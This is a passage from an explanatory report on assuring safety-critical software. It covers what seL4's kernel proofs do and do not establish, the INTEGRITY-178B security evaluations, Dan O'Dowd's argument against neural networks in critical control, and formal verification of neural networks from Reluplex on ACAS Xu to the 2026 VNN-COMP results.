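- **Devices that write straight to memory.** Such devices must be absent or behave properly, which means that somebody has to verify their drivers. An IOMMU can confine them, but none of the verified configurations takes an IOMMU into account.
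- **Timing channels.** The confidentiality theorem does not cover them, as the previous section explained.

The proofs also apply only to a single core. Heiser reports that work has begun on a "multikernel" version, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. Timing channels may be harder to fix because some of the obstacles are in the chips. Sison (2026), who works on proving that seL4 can close these channels, cites tests in which x86 and Arm processors had no instruction to clear much of the state inside a core, so software cannot close some of the channels on those chips.

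Experience suggests that it matters what the proof covers. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. A 2026 release fixed more of these small defects after an audit. The Foundation has an interest in reporting that the verified code has had no defects, but the defects it reports in unverified code count against its own product, which makes that part of the report more believable.

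### How long the kernel can take

A kernel call always finishes, but none of these theorems covers timing, including how long a call can take. This matters for partitions because seL4 runs with interrupts disabled during most of its own work, so the timer interrupt that starts flight control's window may be handled late.

The team calculated an upper limit on the delay separately. A tool combined the possible paths through the machine code with a model of one Arm processor and found the slowest path. The first attempt gave delays of around one second, so the team reworked the slow operations. By 2014 the limit was 481 microseconds, made up of 436 for the longest stretch without a break and up to 45 for handling the interrupt. The longest delay the team measured was 95 microseconds, so the true worst case lies between the two. A delay of 481 microseconds would use up almost 5% of a 10 ms window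 on the example computer. Klein and colleagues note that makers of commercial real-time systems typically claim delays of a few microseconds, but they base those claims on testing, and their kernels usually lack memory protection.

This analysis is less certain than the proofs. Engineers worked out some of the loop limits by hand, and the processor's manual gave only ranges for many instruction times. The analysis also went out of date when Arm stopped publishing instruction times. Heiser says the group has recently re-established it for open-source RISC-V processors. His entry in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) still lists the analysis of the newer mixed-criticality version as work in progress.

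### Coverage in late 2026

The proofs apply to particular versions of seL4 on particular processors. The table combines the Foundation's list of verified configurations with its later announcements. "No" means the Foundation has not reported a completed proof.

| Version | C code correct | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
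| 32-bit Arm with virtual machine support | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no | no |

The Foundation's list omits the binary result for RISC-V, but Heiser's 2021 announcement reports it, and so does *The seL4 verification project* by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group that created the kernel.

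Two of the entries date from 2026. The seL4 Foundation announced in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* that Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification work, had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. Proofcraft had earlier finished the correctness proof of the mixed-criticality version on RISC-V and is now adapting that proof to 64-bit Arm.

The mixed-criticality version matters most for control systems because it lets the kernel limit each thread's processor time. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves 80% of the processor for everything else. An overactive driver then cannot starve a control loop, even one with lower priority. The proof took much longer than expected. *seL4 in Australia*, a review by the kernel's developers, predicted that they would finish verifying this design in early 2020.

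### What the proof cost

The first correctness proof took 11 person-years, plus about 9 more for tools and methods that other projects can reuse. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, more than 20 lines for each of the kernel's roughly 8,500 lines of C. According to Heiser, the proofs now total well over a million lines, as the team has proved more properties and covered more processors.

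Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its proof at $362 per line of code, and estimated that repeating the work on a new kernel would cost $127 per line. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software evaluated at EAL6, a level that requires no proof about the code. These are the team's own figures for its own method, but they suggest that proof can be price-competitive with other ways of reaching very high assurance, though not with ordinary development. Later changes also take longer, since a small optimisation that took a day to write typically took two or three days to verify.

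Size is the larger obstacle. Heiser, citing an empirical study, says that effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If seL4's specification took 11 person-years, one ten times as large would take about 100 times the effort, or 1,100 person-years. Dividing the work into separate modules helps. With a specification of size n split into k equal modules, the effort falls from n² to

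k × (n/k)² = n²/k

Verifying ten modules, each with a specification the size of seL4's, would take an estimated 110 person-years. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. The estimate also holds only if the modules can be verified separately, and the parts of a microkernel depend on each other too closely for that.

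In practice, this means keeping each verified component small and using the kernel to isolate the components from one another. Heiser's group is doing this with LionsOS, an operating system that runs on seL4. Most of its components have fewer than 500 lines of code. Its driver for one network controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same hardware. Early trials suggest that largely automatic tools can verify components of this size, and Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027. This approach helps little with software that can't be divided into small, specified parts.

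### Other verified kernels

CertiKOS, from Yale University, has a proof that covers several cores, which seL4's does not. *seL4 in Australia* says that this required a simpler, more restricted kernel and some loss of speed, and that the main technique would not extend directly to seL4. This is an account of a rival system, but the trade-off is real, because programs running at the same time are much harder to reason about.

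More recent projects have written kernels in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors, and verified them with a tool called Verus. Atmosphere, a microkernel from the University of Utah, is one example. Verus passes most of the detailed reasoning to an automatic solver, so people write far less proof by hand, but users have to trust the solver and the Rust compiler. The seL4 proofs down to the C code depend on a much smaller proof checker, and on some processors a separate check covers the compiler's output.

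### Where seL4 runs

Heiser reports that seL4 has protected autonomous aircraft for years, including a drone that hackers at a 2021 conference failed to take over. The Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped seL4 in production cars since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60. The company MEP uses it in a system for voice communication between aircraft and the ground. *seL4 in Australia* also reports its use in a communication device approved for defence use up to the secret level.

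MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Research Laboratory have created a satellite flight software platform on Magnetite, the seL4-based system mentioned earlier. The engineering company DornerWorks is adding a virtual machine so that satellite makers can run all their old flight software in it and move the programs onto the platform one at a time. The summit abstract describes the platform's development but does not report a launch.

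None of these uses is a certified flight control computer on an airliner. This may be partly because seL4 is difficult to build on. It comes with no file system, no network software and almost no drivers. Heiser says most successful deployments involved either its creators or several graduates of his university. He expects LionsOS and a commercial alternative, Kry10 OS, to change this.

### How regulators credit proof

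In aviation, an applicant would claim credit for a proof through DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, which allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The applicant must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, and must justify every assumption. To claim credit for the machine code from a proof about the source code, the applicant must also show that compilation preserved the proved property. seL4's binary check provides this evidence, but not yet for 64-bit Arm or x86. The applicant would still have to test on the real hardware, verify the boot and assembly code by conventional means, and supply the plans and traced requirements needed for any software under DO-178C.

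Kry10's safety manual explains how to build a product on its operating system that an authority could certify for industrial safety. The organisers of a panel at the 2026 seL4 summit described a deadlock in which authorities will not require formal verification until the tools mature and there are enough specialists, and companies will not invest in tools or specialists until authorities create a market.

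European security law may go further. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU. Products that follow an official "harmonised" standard are presumed to comply. The draft standard for operating systems, EN 304 626, originally did not mention formal verification, so a maker with a proved kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors.

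June Andronick, who heads both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed three additions to the standard that would let makers use formal verification to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. Andronick reported in the summit abstracts that the drafters had accepted all three, but the standard was not yet final. Proofcraft sells verification of seL4 and would benefit if the final standard keeps the additions.

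## The view that learned components should be kept out of critical control

Some engineers conclude from work on critical kernels that if a component cannot be built with the same care, it should not be used in a system that can kill people. The best-known advocate of this view is Dan O'Dowd, who in 1982 founded Green Hills Software, which makes the INTEGRITY operating systems. In January 2022 he launched the Dawn Project, a campaign against unsafe software in critical systems, with a full-page newspaper advertisement attacking Tesla's driving software.

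Green Hills sells operating systems to carmakers, aircraft makers and the military, so it would gain if regulators adopted O'Dowd's standard. Asked about this in Fox Business' *Elon Musk 'trash'-talks software CEO's Full Self-Driving slam*, O'Dowd replied that a product's competitors are the best source of information about its faults.

### Why reliability cannot be tested in

O'Dowd begins his argument with faults that tests miss. The example in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 884 transcript* (2026), an August interview, is a race condition. Two tasks each compute a value and store it in the same place, and the program works as long as they finish in their usual order. One time in a million, a small delay reverses the order and leaves the wrong value in memory. The program may then run for a long time before it crashes. If the delay occurs only in conditions that the laboratory never reproduces,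 such as extreme cold in Alaska, laboratory testing will not find the fault.

Green Hills therefore looks for the cause of a race as well as its symptoms. Its engineers search the logs of a running program for stores so close together that nothing guarantees their order. This way, they can find races that have not yet caused a failure.

Other measures are meant to keep faults out of the code. Green Hills' programmers use a subset of C that leaves out operations whose results the language does not define, such as dividing the lowest 32-bit integer by −1, the bad case in the earlier division example. They may use memcpy, a standard function that copies a block of memory without checking that it fits, only if they defend the choice in a meeting with O'Dowd and five or six others. O'Dowd talks of looking at the same piece of code 100 times and of spending thousands of dollars per line. That cost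 is several times what seL4's developers reported for their kernel and its proof together, so by the makers' own figures proof was cheaper.

O'Dowd does not expect all software to be written like this. Green Hills concentrates on the code that everything else depends on for security and reliability. It does not let AI write that code, because O'Dowd considers AI too erratic for work that has to be right every time.

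*Dan O'Dowd is the billionaire who says our cars & infrastructure are horribly vulnerable* (Brad Templeton, 2022) describes O'Dowd's objection to neural networks. He argues that their programmers do not understand how they work, and fix a mistake by adding training data until the network stops making it. He accepts that this can improve a network but says testing can never prove it reliable, and he wants opaque networks barred from critical applications.

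Retraining a neural network differs from ordinary debugging. A programmer who fixes a race condition by making one task wait for the other can explain why that race will not happen again. A developer who retrains a network on a thousand more pictures of school buses can confirm that it now classifies the test pictures correctly, but has no comparable reason to expect it to recognise the next bus. Retraining can also change every weight, so the network may start to fail on pictures it used to get right. The developer can test for this only on the pictures available.

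### Support from outside the industry

The roboticist Alan Winfield made a related argument about aircraft autopilots in *Part 1: Autonomous Systems and Safety* (Winfield, 2017). He explains that autopilots do not learn because safety approval assumes that the approved system will never change. That rules out networks that keep training in service, but a developer can avoid the problem by freezing the weights before approval. His second objection, which applies to frozen networks too, is that it is impossible to look inside a trained network and find out why it makes a particular decision. "Impossible" is too strong now that researchers can explain parts of some networks, but they are a long way from tracing a safety requirement to a set of weights.

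The safety engineer Peter Ladkin puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the network. In *AI and safety*, Ladkin (2018) argued that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, already provides a way to deal with AI in critical systems, which is to demonstrate safety for the specific function the network would perform. He was answering a colleague who had argued on a mailing list that engineers could deal with AI in such systems only by building up experience of what goes wrong. In practice, Ladkin's approach keeps networks out of any function for which nobody can supply the demonstration.

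According to a guest on episode 421 of the podcast Embedded.fm, the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, treats relying heavily on testing at the end of development as a sign of poor safety culture.

*SafeDeep*, a Mälardalen University research project on neural networks for aircraft, starts from the premise that deep networks cannot rely on traditional design assurance. In *Assured Learning*, the research company Galois says it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to get current networks approved under civil aviation rules. Both agree with O'Dowd about the problem, but they are looking for ways to make networks acceptable instead of banning them.

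### The INTEGRITY-178B evaluations

O'Dowd's claim that careful work can keep faults out rests largely on Green Hills' record. Much of that record is secret because military customers cannot or will not discuss it. The main public evidence is two security evaluations of INTEGRITY-178B, a separation kernel. Green Hills Software (2011) says the kernel is used in the F-22, F-35 and B-2 military aircraft and in the Boeing 787 and Airbus A380 airliners.

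The evaluators measured it against the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (SKPP), which the Information Assurance Directorate of the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in 2007. A protection profile is a template of security requirements for one class of product.

NIAP, the US government body that oversees Common Criteria evaluations, reported the first evaluation in *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008). A commercial laboratory, SAIC, examined one version of the kernel on one circuit card with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. NIAP's 2011 report of the same title covers the second evaluation, which examined a newer version on the same model of card. Each report applies only to the exact version and hardware it names, so neither covers the multicore successor, INTEGRITY-178 tuMP,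 or the computers in most of the aircraft on Green Hills' list.

Green Hills describes the result as EAL6+, meaning EAL6 with some stricter requirements, and O'Dowd calls it the highest security certification anyone has received. Both NIAP reports state that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level". The profile had replaced many of the standard requirements with its own, so the resulting mixture matched no level on the scale. The kernel did satisfy the profile's own grade, "High Robustness", and EAL6+ is a reasonable approximation of it, but the scale has a higher level, EAL7.

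The evidence was still unusually thorough. Green Hills' automated tests exercised every instruction and every branch, and the evaluators reran the whole suite. For both versions, NSA staff then attacked the installed system with tools that included some of their own, and judged it resistant to highly capable attackers.

The limits of the evaluation matter to anyone building on the kernel:

- The evaluated system contained no device drivers. Users had to supply their own and run them inside partitions.
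- In 2008 NIAP reported that security did not depend on other devices connected to the card. In 2011, for the same model of card, it warned that some of them might have to be trusted.
- The processor's second-level cache was switched off in the 2011 evaluation, partly to stop programs from using it to leak information. NIAP expected customers to want it on for speed and warned of serious security implications.
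- Some hidden channels between partitions remained. The kernel could narrow them at a cost in performance, but the evaluation assumed that programs would be trustworthy enough not to exploit them.

### A proof about a model

The evaluation also included mathematical work using the ACL2 theorem prover. Richards (2010), who worked for the avionics company Rockwell Collins, describes this work in *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel*.

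The proof concerns the flow of information. It treats the kernel as a function, system, that takes the state of the whole machine, s, and returns the next state. A graph, G, lists for every item in the state which other items may influence its next value. The analysts then defined a second function, system\*, that computes each item separately and sees only the inputs that G lists for it. The theorem is:

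system(s) = system\*(G, s)

If the two always agree, G has left out no flow of information. On the example flight computer, G might list nothing from the logger's partition as an influence on flight control's memory. The theorem would then show that the logger cannot affect that memory through the modelled kernel. But the theorem alone does not establish separation, because a graph in which everything influences everything also satisfies it. Somebody still has to check that the forbidden connections are missing from the graph.

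To prove the theorem, the analysts first established two facts about each kernel function f and its graph:

- If two states agree on everything the graph lists as an influence on item x, then x has the same value in both states after f runs.
- f changes nothing except the items that the graph lists as changeable.

Richards illustrates this with a function that removes an entry from a linked list in which each entry records the locations of the next and previous entries. The function's graph allows it to change only the list's links and the record of the list's first entry, using only their current values and the function's arguments. The proof assumes that the entry is in the list, so every part of the kernel that calls the function has to guarantee this.

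The proof is about a model that the analysts wrote by hand in ACL2's language. The model closely follows the C code, action by action, so that people can compare the two, but no theorem connects them. If the C code set the wrong link and the reviewers missed it, the proof would still succeed. seL4's proof does cover the C code and exposed many defects in it, although INTEGRITY-178B's code had already been through aviation certification when the analysts modelled it.

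| Part of the system | What the assurance rested on |
|---|---|
| Information flow in the model of the hardware-independent code | Mathematical proof, some of it not checked by computer |
| Match between the model and the C code | Comparison by people |
| Code specific to the processor and card | Review by people, using a list of good practices from NIAP |
| Reaching a secure state at startup | Separate evidence, assumed in the proof |
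| The finished system on its card | Automated tests and the NSA's attacks |

The evaluations therefore support O'Dowd's belief in small size, strict rules and repeated review, but they do not show that the code is free of faults.

### What became of the protection profile

The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011, four years after publishing it, and sec-certs' *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* gives the archive date as 1 September. Green Hills still advertises INTEGRITY-178 as the only operating system certified against the profile, but this is less impressive than it sounds because competitors had only those four years to get certified.

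NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* reports that the agency had trouble with cost, complexity, scale and keeping certificates up to date when it applied the Separation Kernel Protection Profile to complex commodity platforms. Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) adds that the agency would no longer support certifying operating systems in general, and would look at evidence for whole systems in their context. The agency still considered separation kernels a sound design choice and advised industry to keep using the profile as a reference.

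Two competitors disagreed about the old certificates in the same article. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, which sells PikeOS, argued that nobody had maintained them, so any flaw discovered since then remained in the certified version. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called this technically correct but irrelevant, because the company gives customers updated code with evidence prepared to the same standard. No public evaluation under the profile covers the updated code, though his claim may well be true. In Europe, the certMILS research project published a replacement template, the *Base MILS Platform Protection Profile* (2018), with a common core for separation kernels and optional modules.

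### Whether anything can be unhackable

O'Dowd goes further than the evaluators and claims to know how to write software that never fails and cannot be hacked. Templeton asked two security specialists about this claim. One of them, Moshe Shlisel, who runs the automotive security company GuardKnox and works with Green Hills, called an unhackable system a contradiction in terms. He thinks designers should assume attackers will get in and plan for it.

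Mark Miller of Agoric, which builds programming tools around capabilities, the access-control idea that seL4 also uses, raised a different problem, which is that a carmaker buying secure software has to trust the supplier. To check the work properly, the carmaker would need to know as much as the supplier, and it would then gain little from delegating. Miller thinks such problems can be managed but never solved. A published, machine-checked proof would help because the buyer could rerun the check. The detailed results of the INTEGRITY-178B evaluations, by contrast, are proprietary.

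O'Dowd replies that the experts are defeatist, and that their belief in inevitable flaws has kept them from looking for methods that work. This is partly right, since seL4's developers proved results that many would once have thought impractical. But they list the assumptions behind their proofs, while the claim "cannot be hacked" is made without any. Even the NIAP reports assume physical security and a trustworthy person to configure the system. Templeton also points out that the secure phone O'Dowd offered as a demonstration only makes calls and sends messages, so users would carry an ordinary smartphone for everything else.

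### Published vulnerabilities

Researchers have found serious flaws in software that Green Hills sold under the INTEGRITY name. NIST's *CVE-2019-7713*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a memory overflow in a remote login program on INTEGRITY RTOS 5.0.4. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10 (*CVE-2019-7713*, 2019). A second flaw in the same program revealed memory addresses (NIST, *CVE-2019-7715*).

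Later in 2019 the US cybersecurity agency CISA named INTEGRITY among several operating systems affected by remotely exploitable flaws in a network package called IPnet. According to CISA's *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update E)*, methods of attack were already public. Green Hills told CISA that it had informed affected users and was offering them consulting services.

None of these flaws is in the evaluated kernel. INTEGRITY RTOS is a different product from INTEGRITY-178B, and Interpeak wrote both the login program and IPnet. SecurityWeek reports that Interpeak had licensed IPnet to several operating system makers before Wind River bought the company in 2006. The overflow occurs in the code that prints a command prompt, and INTEGRITY-178B has no command prompt, according to the 2008 validation report.

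The episode supports one of O'Dowd's rules, to avoid building critical products on code that others wrote to a lower standard. It also shows that his own company did not always follow it in its wider product range.

Jaenicke said in 2020 that nobody had published a vulnerability in INTEGRITY-178 or its multicore successor. This is consistent with very good code, but it is weaker evidence than the NSA's attacks, because few independent researchers can examine software made for military aircraft.

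### An explainable system or a safer one

Templeton likes to ask people to choose between an explainable system and an opaque one that has proved twice as safe in testing. Many choose the explainable one, and so does O'Dowd.

Some invented numbers show what this choice involves. Suppose a fleet of cars would kill 100 people a year with the explainable system and 50 with the opaque one, if the tests are right. Choosing the explainable system then costs 50 lives a year. The choice makes sense only if the opaque system is hiding something the tests missed. If there is a 1% chance each year that a hidden fault strikes the whole fleet at once, it would have to kill 5,000 people to cancel the advantage:

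0.01 × 5,000 = 50

O'Dowd worries that, because all the cars of one make run the same software, an attacker who found one flaw could send every car into oncoming traffic. But a fleet running identical hand-written software would have the same weakness, and the defence in both cases is a secure operating system and update process. The case for explainability therefore has to rest on faults that only neural networks have, and on how likely those faults are to survive extensive testing.

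The case for keeping learned components out of critical control may also differ between cars and aircraft. Human drivers crash often enough that a few years of data from a large self-driving fleet can show whether it is safer. Testing cannot show that a flight control system meets aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so "twice as safe in testing" would mean little there.

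### Waymo, Tesla and perception without networks

O'Dowd's judgments about cars do not fit the ban. In the TWiT interview, he calls Waymo's driverless cars vastly more reliable than Tesla's. According to TechFinitive's *Meet Dan O'Dowd, Elon Musk's least favourite billionaire*, his reasons are that Waymo uses several kinds of sensor with backups, tests for a long time with professional drivers, and has fewer accidents than human drivers, while Tesla relies on cameras and gives unfinished software to ordinary customers. He also objects to where Tesla puts the cameras. Those facing a crossing road sit behind the driver's head, so where a human would lean forward to see past a bush, the car has to move its front end into the traffic.

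These criticisms of Tesla are reasonable, but they have nothing to do with neural networks, which Waymo's cars also depend on. O'Dowd accepts Waymo because of its careful testing and good road record, but that kind of evidence is unacceptable under the argument against networks. O'Dowd could resolve this inconsistency by holding cars to a lower standard than bombers or power grids, but instead tells TWiT that power grids, hospitals and self-driving cars pose the same problem.

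There may be no good alternative to learned components. In 2022 O'Dowd planned to build self-driving cars with conventional algorithms, sensors in the roads and messages between vehicles. Templeton writes that this approach was common early on but that developers have largely abandoned it. The messages would give attackers another way in, though O'Dowd believes Green Hills' methods could secure them. By Templeton's figure, a sixth of insurance claims come from collisions with deer. Even secure messages would not help a car detect deer, which do not carry transmitters, so it would still have to cope using its own sensors.

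Strict coding rules and repeated review help ensure that a program does what its author intended, but they do not help the author work out how to recognise a deer in a grid of pixels. Laser sensors make the problem easier, because a hand-written program can use them to detect a solid object in the road without identifying it. The program must still distinguish a bush on the verge from an animal about to jump out.

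Learned components are easier to exclude from aircraft than from cars. Airliners already land automatically by following radio signals from equipment on the ground, and the goal of the Mälardalen project is to have networks detect the runway so that aircraft can land without that equipment. An airline that does without such networks gives up some airports and some flexibility. Carmakers have no comparable system, and Templeton found that very few self-driving developers planned to use no machine learning.

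## The view that neural networks can themselves be verified

O'Dowd argues that testing can never prove a neural network reliable. Researchers in neural network verification agree, and they try to prove properties of networks without relying on tests. Once training stops, the weights are fixed and the network is an ordinary mathematical function. Proving that its output never exceeds a limit doesn't require knowing what any particular weight is for.

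A verification question consists of a network, a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. A tool answers it by proving that the outputs meet the condition for all inputs within those ranges, or by finding inputs for which they do not. Sometimes the tool runs out of time before it can do either.

### Three ways to bound a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and one output:

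y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose y moves a control surface and must never exceed 2.5.

The crudest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the range of each quantity. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both sums using the same x₂. The first sum reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1, so they cannot both equal 2 at once.

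Straight lines preserve that connection. For z between −2 and 2, the line z/2 + 1 never falls below ReLU(z), and it touches it at both ends. Putting the line in place of each ReLU gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2

Now x₂ cancels out, and y is at most 3. This is better but still above 2.5, so the bound is too loose to show whether the network breaks the limit.

The third method splits the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are on, meaning their input is positive. Within each case the network is a linear formula, so its largest value is easy to find.

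| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, so the network respects the limit.

Modern tools combine the last two methods in a technique called branch and bound. Suppose the tool splits only on the first ReLU. If that ReLU is off, the straight line for the other ReLU gives a bound of 2, and this case needs no more work. If it is on, the bound is still 3, so the tool splits that case again. It finishes with three cases instead of four. A tool can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of x₂ in half at zero allows tighter lines, which lower the bound from 3 to about 2.67, and further cuts lower it more.

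### Why the worst case is hard

Each ReLU that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so ten give up to 1,024 cases and 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A cleverer method might avoid most of these cases, but probably can't always do so. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that finding an input that meets given conditions on a ReLU network is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for any NP-complete problem, and such a method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

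Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles, known as 3-SAT, consist of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the values of the three terms in a clause. The formula

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

gives 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the c values of all the clauses gives the total number of clauses only if every clause holds. A tool that could always tell quickly whether the network's output can reach that total would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. (A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

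This is a result about the worst case, and the networks that engineers train may be much easier.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Katz and colleagues tested their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The designers had originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. To save memory, the designers trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table.

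Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers and gives a score to each of five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice with the lowest score is selected.

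The Reluplex tool extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest.

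Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. The proofs took just under eight hours in total. Reluplex also checked a single network used when the aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn. The network was supposed to repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict", but after 11 hours Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Signs of this error had already appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

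The most surprising result was that 35 of 36 networks violated a property that sounds obviously right, which was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The team then decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the property. Experts had written a requirement they did not want, even though the networks have only five inputs, each with a plain physical meaning.

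Reluplex was a large step forward, because earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. But Reluplex was still slow. It timed out on the property that a network never outputs a strong turn command when the aircraft are far apart in height, and on four of the 45 networks tested for another property.

### What the tools could settle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the field's progress since then in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost and set 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

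*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier works. The tool carries straight-line bounds through every operation in the network and checks whether they prove the property. If they do not, it splits the range and tries again on each piece. It is fast mainly because a graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of pieces at once. The tool also automatically adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds.

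ACAS Xu is now an easy test. Three tools settled all 186 questions about its networks, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time, within a limit of 116 seconds each. Many took alpha-beta-CROWN about two seconds. Its results on some of the other networks were more mixed:

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
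| Collins Aerospace predictor of component life | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

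The organisers let competitors propose the questions, and some proposers removed the easy ones, so the success rate on a new network could be higher or lower than 94%.

Levy and Perl wrote in 2026 that formal verification is intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, and they recommend statistical bounds instead. They are wrong about the size limit, since alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which is far larger. But each of those properties concerns small changes to the pixels of one photograph. Within that range most ReLUs stay on or stay off, so the tool has few to split into separate cases. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGG16's parameters, yet more than a third of the properties tested on them remained unresolved. The difficulty depends more on how many units can switch within the range and which kinds of operation the network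 uses than on the parameter count.

Levy and Perl also object that these tools need access to the network's weights. That is a serious obstacle for a regulator examining a company's commercial model, but it matters much less to an aircraft maker that trained the network itself.

The ranges in the image tests can be extremely small. One set of 100 questions is about whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves, for example by 10 micrometres. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 99 of them, but a camera on a vibrating aircraft moves much further than 10 micrometres.

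Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, used a leading method of this kind on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. One network classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay correct even if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. When Kaulen trained the same design for changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Neither network is nearly good enough for a critical function. Proofs about small pixel changes also don't settle whether anyone can specify what a network should recognise in a new image, which a later section discusses.

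### Can the verifiers be trusted?

A proof is only as reliable as the tool that produces it, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate, a new tool with a last-minute bug, gave 955. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94, and alpha-beta-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, though its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

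The organisers can catch a false "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. ACT finished tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers on other networks. It may have a better method for transformers, or a bug. The organisers cannot easily tell which, because the people who set these questions had removed most of those for which a tool could find a counterexample. Other questions have known answers for this reason. One set is 100 logic puzzles turned into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof, and four tools got all of them right.

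In the seL4 proofs down to the C code, an error in the tools that help find a proof does no harm, because a small proof checker has to accept the result. Ladner and colleagues name the same kind of check as a long-term goal for the competition, where a tool that answers "proved" would have to supply a proof that another program can check.

### From a verified network to a verified aircraft

The property about an aircraft directly ahead shows that a proof about a network can mean little for a flight. It covers encounters in which the two aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. The strongest turn the networks can output, 3 degrees per second, would move the drone about 22 feet sideways in that time. The networks rightly never give the all-clear at this point, but advice that could prevent a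 collision has to come much earlier.

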